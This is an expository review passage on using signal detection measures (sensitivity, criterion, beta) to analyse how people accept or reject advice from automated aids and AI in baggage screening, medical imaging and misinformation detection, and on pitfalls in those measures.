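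Other experiments suggest different processes. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid* (Kneeland and Houpt, 2021), people judged line lengths under time pressure with a reliable but imperfect aid. Their response times suggested that on each trial they used either the aid or the lines, but not both, and answered as soon as they had finished with that source. They seemed to use both sources over the full set of trials, so they were probably alternating. This is close to copying the aid on some trials, and the pattern held whether or not the researchers paid for performance or let people see the aid fail during training.

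By contrast, a shift in criterion was enough to explain the results of *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, a perception experiment in which cues predicted whether a series of striped patches would tilt left or right on average. A simple model with only this shift reproduced the effects of correct and incorrect cues, whether they came before or after the patches. The shift had to be larger for cues that came afterwards, when they could no longer affect what people saw. This shows that people can use predictive information roughly as the contingent criterion model describes, though the good fit does not rule out the other models.

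An accumulation model has a threshold for each answer, whereas signal detection theory has a single criterion between the two answers. Lowering one threshold resembles a shift in c. Raising both makes a person slower and more careful but need not move c. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found that people who judged X-rays for fractures were 90 milliseconds slower when they believed the advice came from an AI than when they believed it came from other participants, but agreed with both kinds of advice equally often. In the researchers' model, the delay came from higher thresholds for AI advice, with no difference in how fast the evidence built up.

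Van Maanen and colleagues' best-fitting model also let the thresholds depend on whether the advice was correct, which participants could not have known before they looked at the X-ray. Strickland and colleagues had ruled out such thresholds as circular. Some of what van Maanen and colleagues call caution may therefore be a response to the evidence. The delay was measured directly and does not depend on the model, and neither c nor an agreement rate would have revealed it.

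## What changes when the "signal" is the correctness of the advice?

When the signal is the correctness of the advice, c measures how readily a person accepts advice, regardless of its content. Most of the experiments described so far used event coding, in which the signal was something in the world, such as a bomb in a bag, and c measured a lean towards one answer about it. Some researchers who study AI advice instead use advice coding, which scores whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The sign of c then depends on whether correct advice or the AI's error is treated as the signal.

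### Correct advice as the signal

Suppose a dermatologist judges a mole to be harmless, and an AI then classifies it as cancer. The dermatologist can accept or reject the advice:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Hit | Miss |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A positive (conservative) c now means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative (liberal) c means a tendency to accept it. d' measures how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice.

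In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues applied this coding to ten existing datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Among other tasks, dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists judged lesions in the colon, and laypeople tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews. The researchers scored only the cases in which the person's own answer differed from the AI's, because they assumed that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. When there are two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement.

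In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right. People adopted its answer in 34% of these. In another 13% the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of these. The hit rate is therefore 0.34 and the false-alarm rate 0.20, with z values of −0.41 and −0.84:

- d' = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43
- c = −0.5 × (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

People were only slightly better than chance at telling when the AI was right, and they were reluctant to change their minds. These results come from pooled rates. Berger and colleagues also estimated d' and c for each dataset and found large differences between them.

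To predict how often people will be right with advice, they combined the two rates with the accuracy of the person and of the AI. Let a be the person's accuracy alone, A the AI's accuracy, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

accuracy with advice = a × A + a × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − a) × A × H

The first term covers cases that both the person and the AI get right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the person accepts it. With the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If people had responded to advice at the pooled rates, their accuracy would have been 64%, far below the 87% they could have reached by copying the AI.

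The formula assumes that the person and the AI err independently, which is not quite true, because they tended to fail on the same cases. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and people were wrong, so both were right in 56%. People's own accuracy was about 69%. If errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right in about 40% of cases, but the actual figure was 34%.

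### The AI's error as the signal

A human overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors, so an error is a natural choice of signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose this in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Sensitivity is then how well people detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error, given some evidence of one.

Applied to the pooled figures from the ten datasets, this coding makes rejecting wrong advice a hit and rejecting correct advice a false alarm:

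| | Signal: correct advice | Signal: the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 34% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 66% |
| d' | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| β | 1.31 | 0.76 |

Every rate of accepting becomes a rate of rejecting, which reverses the sign of its z value, and hits and false alarms change places. Together, these changes leave d' the same but reverse the sign of c. The same people can therefore be correctly described as conservative about accepting advice or as liberal about reporting errors. Berger and colleagues use correct advice as the signal, although they cite Langer, Baum and Schlicker for the idea of treating advice-taking as signal detection. Anyone who compares values of c across this literature has to check what each study counted as a hit.

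The choice of signal also affects which failures a researcher notices. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss testing this by having overseers monitor a system and recording whether they detect its errors and correctly override it. If such a test counted only the errors caught in disagreements, the people in the ten datasets would score 80%, even though they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people who reject everything unusual lose points.

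A low d' may reflect a lack of usable cues rather than poor judgement by the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, points out that overseers need cues that are accessible and arrive in time. If the AI shows only a verdict, even a careful overseer may have no cues for judging whether it is correct.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too, which requires a standard of fairness. Suppose an AI shortlists a smaller share of women than of men for a job, and an overseer objects. The objection is a hit if fairness means equal shares, but it may be a false alarm if fairness means equal chances for equally qualified people. Changing the standard can therefore change an overseer's d' and c even if the overseer behaves the same way.

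### How readily should people accept advice?

The rule for the ideal β applies here with p as the probability that the AI is right in a disagreement. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best β for accepting advice is 13/21, or 0.62. With a d' of 0.43, the best c is ln 0.62 / 0.43, which is −1.12. At that c, people would have accepted about 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They actually accepted 34% and 20%.

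The next table shows what this would have been worth, assuming that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees.

| Response to disagreements | c | Correct answers per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | – | 69.0 |
| What people did | 0.63 | 73.5 |
| Neutral, same d' | 0 | 75.9 |
| Accept all advice | – | 77.0 |
| Best criterion, same d' | −1.12 | 77.5 |
| Tell correct from wrong advice perfectly | – | 90.0 |

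Accepting more advice would have helped, but with such a low d', even the best criterion yields only half a correct answer more than accepting all of it. Better discrimination could produce a larger gain.

Berger and colleagues compared advice with a procedure in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In the abstract, they attribute the difference to people's poor discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, and in the body of the paper they name too little use of advice as a second cause. On the pooled figures, the second person discriminates hardly any better than the people who received advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right and 53% of those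 in which it was wrong, which gives a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. Someone with the advised people's d' and the second person's c would be right in 76.7 of 100 cases, so the difference in c accounts for most of the advantage.

The second person's negative c arises because the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people. It cannot reflect a willingness to accept advice, because this person never received any. An advice-coded c therefore needs a baseline from people without advice, just as an event-coded c does.

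The best c also changes with the relative accuracy of the two sides. If their errors are independent, the best β is a × (1 − A) / [(1 − a) × A], which equals 1 when they are equally accurate. For a person with a d' of 0.43:

| Task | Person alone | AI | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | −4.3 |
| Equally accurate person and AI | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Tone of book reviews | 88% | 84% | 0.8 |

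People should have accepted almost all the advice about the hotel reviews, while a c of 0.63 would have been nearly ideal for the book reviews.

People who are worse at a task should generally accept more advice about it. Berger and colleagues split people into low, middle and high performers and found no systematic difference in bias between the low and high groups, which suggests that people did not adapt their use of advice to their own ability. Neither d' nor c changed in a consistent direction in 16 further conditions, in which the AI gave explanations or people saw extra information such as its accuracy.

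All this assumes that accepting wrong advice is no worse than rejecting correct advice. If it is about 2.1 times as bad, the best β rises from 0.62 to 1.31, and the observed c of 0.63 is optimal. Lawmakers may also consider accepting wrong advice the worse error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but has no matching requirement about too much scepticism. The paper suggests that this could reflect a choice to tolerate some human error so that decisions stay with people, and that providers may have an incentive to encourage overseers to overcorrect. Someone who wants the most accurate decisions and someone who wants human control could disagree about whether the same c is too high.

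### What is lost when only disagreements count

Leaving out the cases in which the person and the AI agreed removes about two-thirds of the data, including the cases in which both are wrong. By the figures above, the AI makes 23 errors in 100 cases, and the person's first answer contains the same error in 10 of them. Noticing these errors is part of an overseer's job, but a score based on disagreements does not count failures to notice them.

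Including the agreements can reverse the sign of c. If we again assume that people keep every answer the AI agrees with, they reject about 10 of the AI's 23 errors and 14 of its 77 correct answers.

| | Disagreements only | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| c, signal is correct advice | 0.63 | −0.52 |
| c, signal is the AI's error | −0.63 | 0.52 |
| d' | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The same people look reluctant to accept advice when only disagreements are counted, and reluctant to reject it when all cases are counted. Both descriptions are correct, because people usually had no reason to reject an answer that matched their own, but seldom gave way when the AI's answer differed. With correct advice as the signal, their c over all cases was about −0.22 before they saw the advice and −0.52 afterwards, which shows that the advice moved their answers towards the AI's.

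Scores based on disagreements also rest on few cases. In one of the skin-cancer datasets, 20 dermatologists each judged 24 images. At the average rates, each would have disagreed with the AI about eight times, and the AI would have been wrong in about three of those.

Like RAIR and RSR, an advice-coded c ignores the direction of the advice. Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of the AI's "cancer" verdicts after first answering "harmless", but only 10% of its "harmless" verdicts after first answering "cancer". If the two kinds of disagreement are equally common and the AI is right equally often in both, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, so c is 0 even though the doctor leans heavily towards "cancer". The harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy also can't be weighted separately, because accepting wrong advice can lead to either.

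An experiment on betting shows why the direction of advice can matter. Elder and colleagues (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, asked people whether to bet that their team would win a series of basketball games, with a more reliable AI, a less reliable one or none. They used event coding, so c measured general readiness to bet. With the more reliable AI, d' rose and people more often followed recommendations not to bet, but neither c nor their compliance with recommendations to bet changed. A single advice-coded c might have shown that people accepted more advice, but not that the increase came only from recommendations not to bet.

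### Can a first answer serve as the baseline?

Many experiments on AI advice ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice, which reveals where they disagree with the AI. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to switch than people who see the case and the advice together, and this would raise c. People may therefore be more accepting of an AI that shows its verdict immediately than these experiments suggest.

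The time between the two answers also matters. In the colonoscopy study that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, endoscopists judged 504 video clips alone, then again with AI advice at least two weeks later. Some would have changed their answers even without advice, and because there were only two possible answers, any change after disagreeing with the AI counts as accepting its advice. If people are less consistent when they are wrong, they will seem to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice, and d' will be above zero even if they ignored the AI.

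Four of the ten datasets contained no first answers, so the researchers estimated acceptance by comparing people with and without advice. In one of the four, ChatGPT 3.5 checked headlines and was unsure about 65% of the true ones. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong advice, but it does not recommend an answer, so it is unclear what accepting it would mean.

Earlier advice can also influence people's first answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by von Felten and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Each person used two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and one trained mostly on dengue cases. With the second model, people chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw the advice for that patient. As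 people's first answers move towards the AI's, disagreements become rarer, and the score no longer measures influence that has become a habit.

### Measures that count changed answers

Von Felten and colleagues used RAIR and RSR, the two ratios for switching to correct advice and keeping a correct answer against wrong advice. These are advice-coded rates under other names. RAIR is the hit rate in disagreements, and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. The group means can therefore be turned into rough values of d' and c:

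| Model's training data | RAIR | RSR | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.92 |

The researchers concluded that people noticed the second model's one-sidedness and relied on their own judgement instead. The rise in c fits this. But d' also fell below zero, which means that people accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice (25% against 12%). Greater reluctance to accept advice could not alone make d' negative. People may have rejected the correct dengue diagnoses as implausible because the instructions described dengue as very rare.

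The conversion is only approximate with three diseases, because the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and neither ratio counts those cases. The researchers also showed equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions from each model, which made the models comparable but meant that the AI was right only half the time, much less often than either model was on its test data.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose a larger set of measures. They sort decisions into eight patterns by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right or wrong. Their "automation bias" score compares the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. Their "self-anchoring bias" score compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer against correct advice with the odds of switching. They calculated both scores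 for four studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's output and answered again.

When each pattern makes up a small share of all cases, H is roughly 1 / (1 + self-anchoring), and F is roughly automation bias / (1 + automation bias). This gives approximate values of c:

| Study | Automation bias | Self-anchoring | H | F | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 0.21 | 1.90 | 34% | 17% | 0.7 |
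| X-rays of the spine | 0.19 | 0.20 | 83% | 16% | 0.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.30 | 0.96 | 51% | 23% | 0.4 |
| MRI scans of the knee | 0.02 | 6.94 | 13% | 2% | 1.6 |

The endoscopy rates, which come from about 12,000 pairs of answers, are almost the same as the pooled rates in the ten datasets. The X-ray result looks much better, but it comes from seven orthopaedists who judged 12 images each. The radiologists who judged the MRI scans hardly ever accepted advice. They and the AI were about equally accurate (79% and 80%), so a neutral c would have been close to ideal. This supports the researchers' view that the radiologists ignored too much correct advice.

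Campagner and colleagues prefer these odds ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because the ratios use the whole sample. But adding the cases in which the person and the AI agreed provides no new information about how people respond to wrong advice. The scores also mix discrimination with bias. If the people in the ten datasets kept their d' of 0.43 and moved c from 0.63 to −0.63, their automation bias would rise from about 0.25 to 1.9 and their self-anchoring would fall from 1.9 to 0.25. A change in only one of the scores could come from a change in d', in c or in both. An automation bias score of 1 means that people give in to wrong advice about half the time, so it is not a natural sign of safety.

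Two other measures in the paper use information that is left out of scores based on disagreements. One of them, "appropriate reliance", also covers cases where the person and the AI agree, using changes in the person's confidence. If both are right, a rise in confidence counts in the person's favour, and if both are wrong, a fall does. An overseer who begins to doubt a shared mistake therefore gets some credit even without changing the answer.

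The "influence index" measures how much closer people's answers came to the AI's after they saw the advice. It subtracts the agreement between the first answer and the AI from the agreement between the final answer and the AI, after correcting both for chance. Movement towards wrong advice also counts as influence, so a high index doesn't show that people used the AI well. The index was 0.27 for the X-rays and 0.13 for endoscopy. For the MRI scans it was 0.00, even though the radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases. The zero is probably too low, because the paper also gives values between 0.04 and 0.15 for specialists and sub-specialists, with and without explanations from the AI. Either way, most of the agreement was there before the radiologists saw the advice.

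## What else can move the measured criterion?

A person's measured c can change even if they use the aid as before or don't use it at all. This can happen when the person and the aid find the same cases hard, when the evidence doesn't fit the standard curves, when a score is based on very few cases, or when the task changes along with the aid.

Some of these influences move c in opposite directions after an alert and after no alert, which raises both compliance and reliance. Others raise or lower c equally with or without an alert, which changes compliance and reliance by equal and opposite amounts.

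### When the person and the aid are fooled by the same cases

Suppose a screener and a scanner each have a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, and their evidence is correlated at 0.5 among harmless bags and among bags with a weapon. Harmless bags that trigger an alert then tend to look more suspicious to the screener than other harmless bags do. On the screener's evidence scale, the average harmless bag lies one standard deviation below the neutral point, but the average harmless bag that triggers an alert lies only 0.24 standard deviations below it.

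If the screener never sees the scanner's output, they will still stop 88.6% of the weapons and 39.4% of the harmless bags among those that trigger an alert. The z values are 1.20 and −0.27, so c is −0.47 for these bags. It is 0.47 for the bags without an alert. Since c over all the bags is 0, the usual formulas give a compliance and a reliance of 0.47 each, which looks like moderate use of the aid.

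| Correlation of the evidence | Apparent compliance and reliance | d' within each output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.24 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.22 |

Researchers can remove the error by measuring a separate unaided baseline for each output, using the same cases that received that output. An ordinary unaided baseline leaves the error in because it averages over all the cases. For bags with an alert, the same-case baseline would be −0.47, and compliance would correctly come out as 0. People who judge the same cases twice may remember some of them, so researchers may prefer to take the baseline from a second group.

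The correlation also changes how far a person should move the criterion, because the alert partly repeats what they have already seen. With equal base rates and payoffs, the screener in the example should lower the criterion by 0.60 after an alert, but the formula for independent judges gives 0.83. If the screener made the correct shift, compliance measured against an ordinary baseline would be 1.13, and a researcher who compared this with 0.83 would report overuse. Compliance measured against the same-case baseline would be 0.66, close to the real shift.

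People may treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own when the two overlap, and so take agreement as separate confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from 2026, examines this error, called "correlation neglect". Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, shows that a more capable AI can make a person who makes this error less accurate. A large shift after an alert could come from high trust in the AI or from not noticing the overlap. Bennouna separates the two by pairing the same workers with different AIs. In the data Bennouna analysed, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

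Overlap matters for design as well as measurement. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) points out that aided accuracy falls when the user tends to be right on the same cases as the aid, and questions the popular idea that aids should imitate human experts. An aid that imitates experts would probably also inflate criterion scores.

### When signal cases vary more than noise cases

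The formulas for d', c and β assume that the evidence varies equally in signal and noise cases. This is probably false in baggage screening, because some weapons are obvious and others barely recognisable, which makes the evidence vary more when a weapon is present.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested what happens to d' when screeners change only their criterion. They showed 31 certified screeners 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. In two of the four blocks, the screeners decided as they would at work. In the other two, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they stopped bags, and the researchers left them out. The other 21 gave these averages:

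| Prohibited items | Instruction | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from training | Decide as usual | 79% | 9% | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Known from training | Be liberal | 90% | 25% | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New | Decide as usual | 58% | 9% | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New | Be liberal | 71% | 25% | 1.27 | 1.19 |

d' was lower under the liberal instruction, but the instruction probably did not make screeners worse at telling weapons from harmless objects. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item, and they spent longer on each image, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

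The last column is a measure that allows for unequal curves:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise curve divided by that of the signal curve. It is called the slope because plotting z(H) against z(F) as a person's criterion moves gives a line with slope s. When s is 1, the curves are equally wide and dₐ is the same as d'. Sterchi and colleagues used a slope of 0.6, as earlier screening studies suggested, which makes the signal curve about 1.7 times as wide as the noise curve. With this slope, dₐ did not change significantly for either kind of item.

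With only 21 people, the experiment could have missed a small change in dₐ. But a second experiment, with 124 screeners, supports the slope. The screeners also rated their confidence, and the researchers treated each confidence level as a possible criterion, which gave several points on the line for each person. The average slope was 0.54.

The next table shows how a slope of 0.6 affects the scores of a person who uses an aid only by moving the criterion. The criterion moves one standard deviation of the noise curve in each direction.

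| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.94 |
| After an alert | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.94 |
| After no alert | 66% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.94 |

The person's ability is the same in all three rows, but d' falls after an alert and rises after no alert. So a lower d' after an alert is poor evidence of copying unless d' is also lower after no alert.

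The distortion of c is milder. A criterion shift of 1 changes c by 0.8, and the usual correction for unequal curves multiplies c by a constant, which is 0.91 at this slope. The correction therefore doesn't change the order of groups with the same slope, but comparisons between tasks with different slopes are less safe.

The error in β matters more when a researcher compares a person with the ideal. If the curves have unequal spreads, the true likelihood ratio at the criterion is the value from the formula multiplied by the slope, s. A screener with a c of 0 appears to have a β of 1, but with a slope of 0.6 the true value is 0.6, which is liberal. The factor cancels in the difference between two values of ln β from conditions with the same slope.

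Unequal curves may also change how we interpret the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which d' was 2.29 for screeners without the aid and 2.33 for those with it. With a slope of 0.6, the same group averages give a dₐ of about 2.01 without the aid and 2.18 with it. So the aid may have slightly improved screeners' discrimination, as well as making them more willing to answer "threat". We can't tell from the averages alone whether the difference in dₐ is larger than chance would produce.

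Sterchi and colleagues recommend checking the hit and false-alarm rates before calculating sensitivity twice, once with a slope of 0.5 and once with a slope of 1. A conclusion that holds for both slopes is fairly safe. They warn against assuming a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 for every task. At low sensitivity, such a slope would imply that people with some criteria do worse than chance, so the slope probably approaches 1 as the items get harder to recognise. Researchers can use confidence ratings to estimate the slope for their own task.

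### When a few cases decide the score

With 100 signal cases and 100 noise cases, an aid that is right 95% of the time gives only five false alerts. A person with a d' of 2 who uses the aid ideally has about a 53% chance of accepting all 95 correct alerts and about a 15% chance of accepting all five false ones. Either result gives a rate of 1, which makes z infinite. The same problem arises in tests of whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, because each item contains few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends applying the loglinear correction and estimating sensitivity across several items.

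The loglinear correction, which replaces a rate with (count + 0.5)/(number of cases + 1), moves every rate towards 50%, with a larger effect when there are fewer cases. Accepting 95 out of 95 alerts gives a corrected rate of 99.5%, while accepting five out of five gives 92%.

The correction can make the same behaviour look different with different aids. Consider people who accept every alert and have a c of 0 without the aid:

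| Aid's accuracy | False alerts per 100 noise cases | Compliance after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 2.24 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.12 |
| 96% | 4 | 1.92 |
| 98% | 2 | 1.77 |

Compliance seems to fall as the aid improves, although everyone in the table does exactly what the aid recommends. A researcher could wrongly conclude that people trust better aids less.

When both rates are above 50%, or both below, the correction pulls c towards 0 and makes large shifts look smaller. When one rate is above 50% and the other below, it can push c away from 0. For example, if a person accepts 86 of 90 correct alerts but only one of ten false ones, c is −0.21 before the correction and −0.28 after it. The correction changes the acceptance rate for false alerts more because there are only ten of them, and raising that low rate makes c more negative.

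Adding everyone's answers together before computing the rates may not solve the problem, because the result can misrepresent every person in the group. If one person has a c of −1, another has a c of 1 and both have a d' of 2, their pooled rates give a d' of 1.28. Sterchi and colleagues found that such pooling could explain why their group's curve fell below the one expected from individuals.

Hierarchical models handle small cells better. Bartlett and McCarley used one for the experiments with blue and orange dots. In this model, each person's d' and c come from population distributions and predict that person's raw counts of hits and false alarms. A count of five out of five needs no correction because it is an ordinary result for someone with a high rate. The model also pulls estimates for people with little data towards the group average, which keeps one unusual answer from producing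 an extreme score.

This requires an assumption about how people differ. Bartlett and McCarley assumed normal distributions, which would fit badly if half the group copied the aid and half ignored it. The safest way to fill the small cell is to add more cases overall. Adding only false alerts would make the aid less accurate and so change how people ought to use it.

### Rare signals and payoffs

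People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. Participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that radiologists also missed more cancers in normal clinical work, where about 1% of cases had the disease during the study, than in a test with many more cancers.

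Part of the effect of a lower base rate is a more conservative criterion, which is sensible when misses and false alarms are equally bad. With a d' of 2, the ideal c rises from 0 to 1.10 as the base rate falls from 50% to 10%. If researchers measured the unaided baseline at 50% and tested the aid at 10%, a person who adjusted ideally would score 1.10 too low on compliance and 1.10 too high on reliance. Most people adjust less than that, so the error would usually be smaller.

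The base rate can change in the field even when no one is testing its effect. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this raises the number of targets and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get. If an airport introduced it in the same month as a new detection aid, c would probably fall, and managers might wrongly attribute the change to the aid.

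Payoffs and rarity can push the criterion in opposite directions. Swanson (2010) observes in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* that screeners who are punished for missing weapons may lower their criterion, while the rarity of weapons may lead them to raise it. If 1% of bags contain a weapon, the two influences should cancel when missing a weapon is 99 times as bad as searching a harmless bag. A neutral c could therefore mean that the two influences cancel or that neither affects the screener.

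The same change in payoffs shifts c more for people with a lower d'. Making misses three times as bad as false alarms lowers the ideal c by ln 3/d', which is 1.10 when d' is 1 and 0.37 when d' is 3. If the unaided and aided sessions have different payoffs, people with a lower d' will therefore seem to have changed their use of the aid more.

Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a point system to encourage participants to adopt a liberal, neutral or conservative bias. Participants screened simulated baggage, alone or with an aid that tended either to miss targets or to give false alarms. The study found no evidence that people agree more with an aid that shares their bias. People answered "target present" faster with the miss-prone aid whichever bias the points encouraged. The aid's misses and false alarms showed no general difference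 in their effects on speed or accuracy.

Raw agreement could easily have suggested otherwise. Suppose half the cases are signals and a liberal person has a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5. This person would agree with an unseen, independent aid that had the same d' and c on 72% of cases, but with an equally sensitive unseen aid that had a c of 0.5 on only 67%. The difference comes entirely from the two aids' criteria.

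Researchers can address the effects of base rates and payoffs by keeping both the same with and without the aid and telling participants what they are. If a study has to use different base rates, the sum of compliance and reliance is safer than either score alone, because a shift that affects every aided case equally cancels out in the sum.

### Practice and workload

Practice mainly improves d', but a higher d' also changes c if the person keeps the same β. With a β of 4, a rise in d' from 1 to 1.5 lowers c from 1.39 to 0.92. If the person worked alone first and with the aid later, this drop would add 0.46 to measured compliance and subtract 0.46 from measured reliance. Someone who stayed neutral (β = 1) throughout would show no such change.

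Novices are especially likely to improve during an experiment. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that visual expertise in screening develops over many hours, and that even professionals need recurrent training to keep it. Researchers can have half the participants start with the aid, which balances the effect of practice if it is the same in both orders. But people could learn less when an aid gives them the answer. In Swanson's experiment, where people searched for abnormal "cells", the amount learned did not differ significantly between those who practised with an aid and those who practised alone. Researchers can check for practice effects more directly by having one group work without the aid for the whole session.

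Workload can raise c by making people stop searching early. Suppose a busy screener with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 gives up on a random quarter of the bags before finding anything suspicious and answers "no threat" for them. The hit rate falls from 84% to 63% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 12%. c rises to 0.42 and d' falls to 1.5, although the screener requires as much evidence as before on every bag they finish searching.

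Stopping early counts as reliance if the screener gives up because the aid is silent, but not if they give up because passengers are queuing. To tell these apart, researchers can keep the other tasks and the time limit the same in both conditions, and record how long people search after each output. Busy people also don't necessarily rely more on automation. Swanson describes the evidence as mixed and cites a 1993 study in which people did not use automation more during busy periods.

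Expecting help can change how people search. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) in which people looked at less of a medical image when they knew that a detection program would mark it afterwards. Their first answers would then be a poor baseline, because expecting the aid had already changed their search. If searching less made people miss more targets, the baseline c would be too high, which would inflate measured compliance and reduce measured reliance. Measuring the baseline in a separate block, where people expect no help, avoids this problem.

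### When the aid shows people where to look

Many aids mark a location on an image as well as giving an alert. The mark can change d', because the person has to find a target before judging it.

Kunar had students without medical training search mammograms for cancer in two experiments with 20 people each. In each condition they saw 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. A simulated detection program drew a red box around 60 of the cancers, put a box in the wrong place on 20 of the cancer images and put no box on the other 20. It also put boxes on 225 of the 900 normal images, so about one box in five marked a cancer.

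In both experiments, d' was highest when the box marked the cancer and lowest when it marked another part of an image with a cancer. c was lowest with a correct box, higher with a wrong box and highest with no box. Kunar describes the low c with correct boxes as a more liberal criterion, but people could not tell correct boxes from wrong ones before looking inside them. They could have lowered their criterion for all boxes, but not for the correct ones alone. The difference in c between correct and wrong boxes more likely comes from how people search, because a box on the cancer leads them to it and a box elsewhere draws them away.

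A change in the hit rate alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a person answers "cancer" for 30% of normal images with a box, 94% of cancers inside the box and 50% of cancers outside it. When the box is wrong instead of correct, d' falls from 2.08 to 0.52 and c rises from −0.52 to 0.26. Both calculations use the same false-alarm rate, so the 0.78 rise in c comes entirely from the lower hit rate.

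Some hits may not be detections. The students only answered whether a cancer was present, so someone who mistook the tissue inside a wrong box for a cancer scored a hit if there was a cancer elsewhere in the image. This makes the measured c too low and d' too high. Researchers can prevent it by asking people to mark the target, as Sterchi and colleagues did in their second experiment. They can measure how much an aid's mark helps the search by comparing it with an alert that gives no location and tracking where people look.

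Kunar's experiments also show that c can change with the timing of the boxes. When people saw the boxes only after giving a first answer, c was lower than when the boxes appeared with the image. People also missed fewer cancers overall (21%, compared with 29%), and false alarms did not differ significantly. However, they missed more of the correctly marked cancers with the later boxes (11%, compared with 6%).

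In the other experiment, people could choose after a first answer whether to see the boxes, and did so for 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared automatically (32% against 26%) and made fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Both differences suggest a more conservative criterion, yet Kunar reports a lower average c. That average combines separate scores for each kind of box, so it need not match the overall rates, particularly when two of the scores are based on at most 20 cancers per person. Because of this mismatch, the reported shift in c is weak evidence that choosing when to see the boxes made people more liberal.

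## Do c and β measure trust?

c and β describe people's answers, while trust is an attitude, so they can show trust only indirectly. Researchers often take the step from one to the other all the same. Meyer and his colleagues call compliance and reliance two related forms of trust. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* brings the theory to people's trust in the output of language models, with nuclear power as an example of a field where misplaced trust would be costly.

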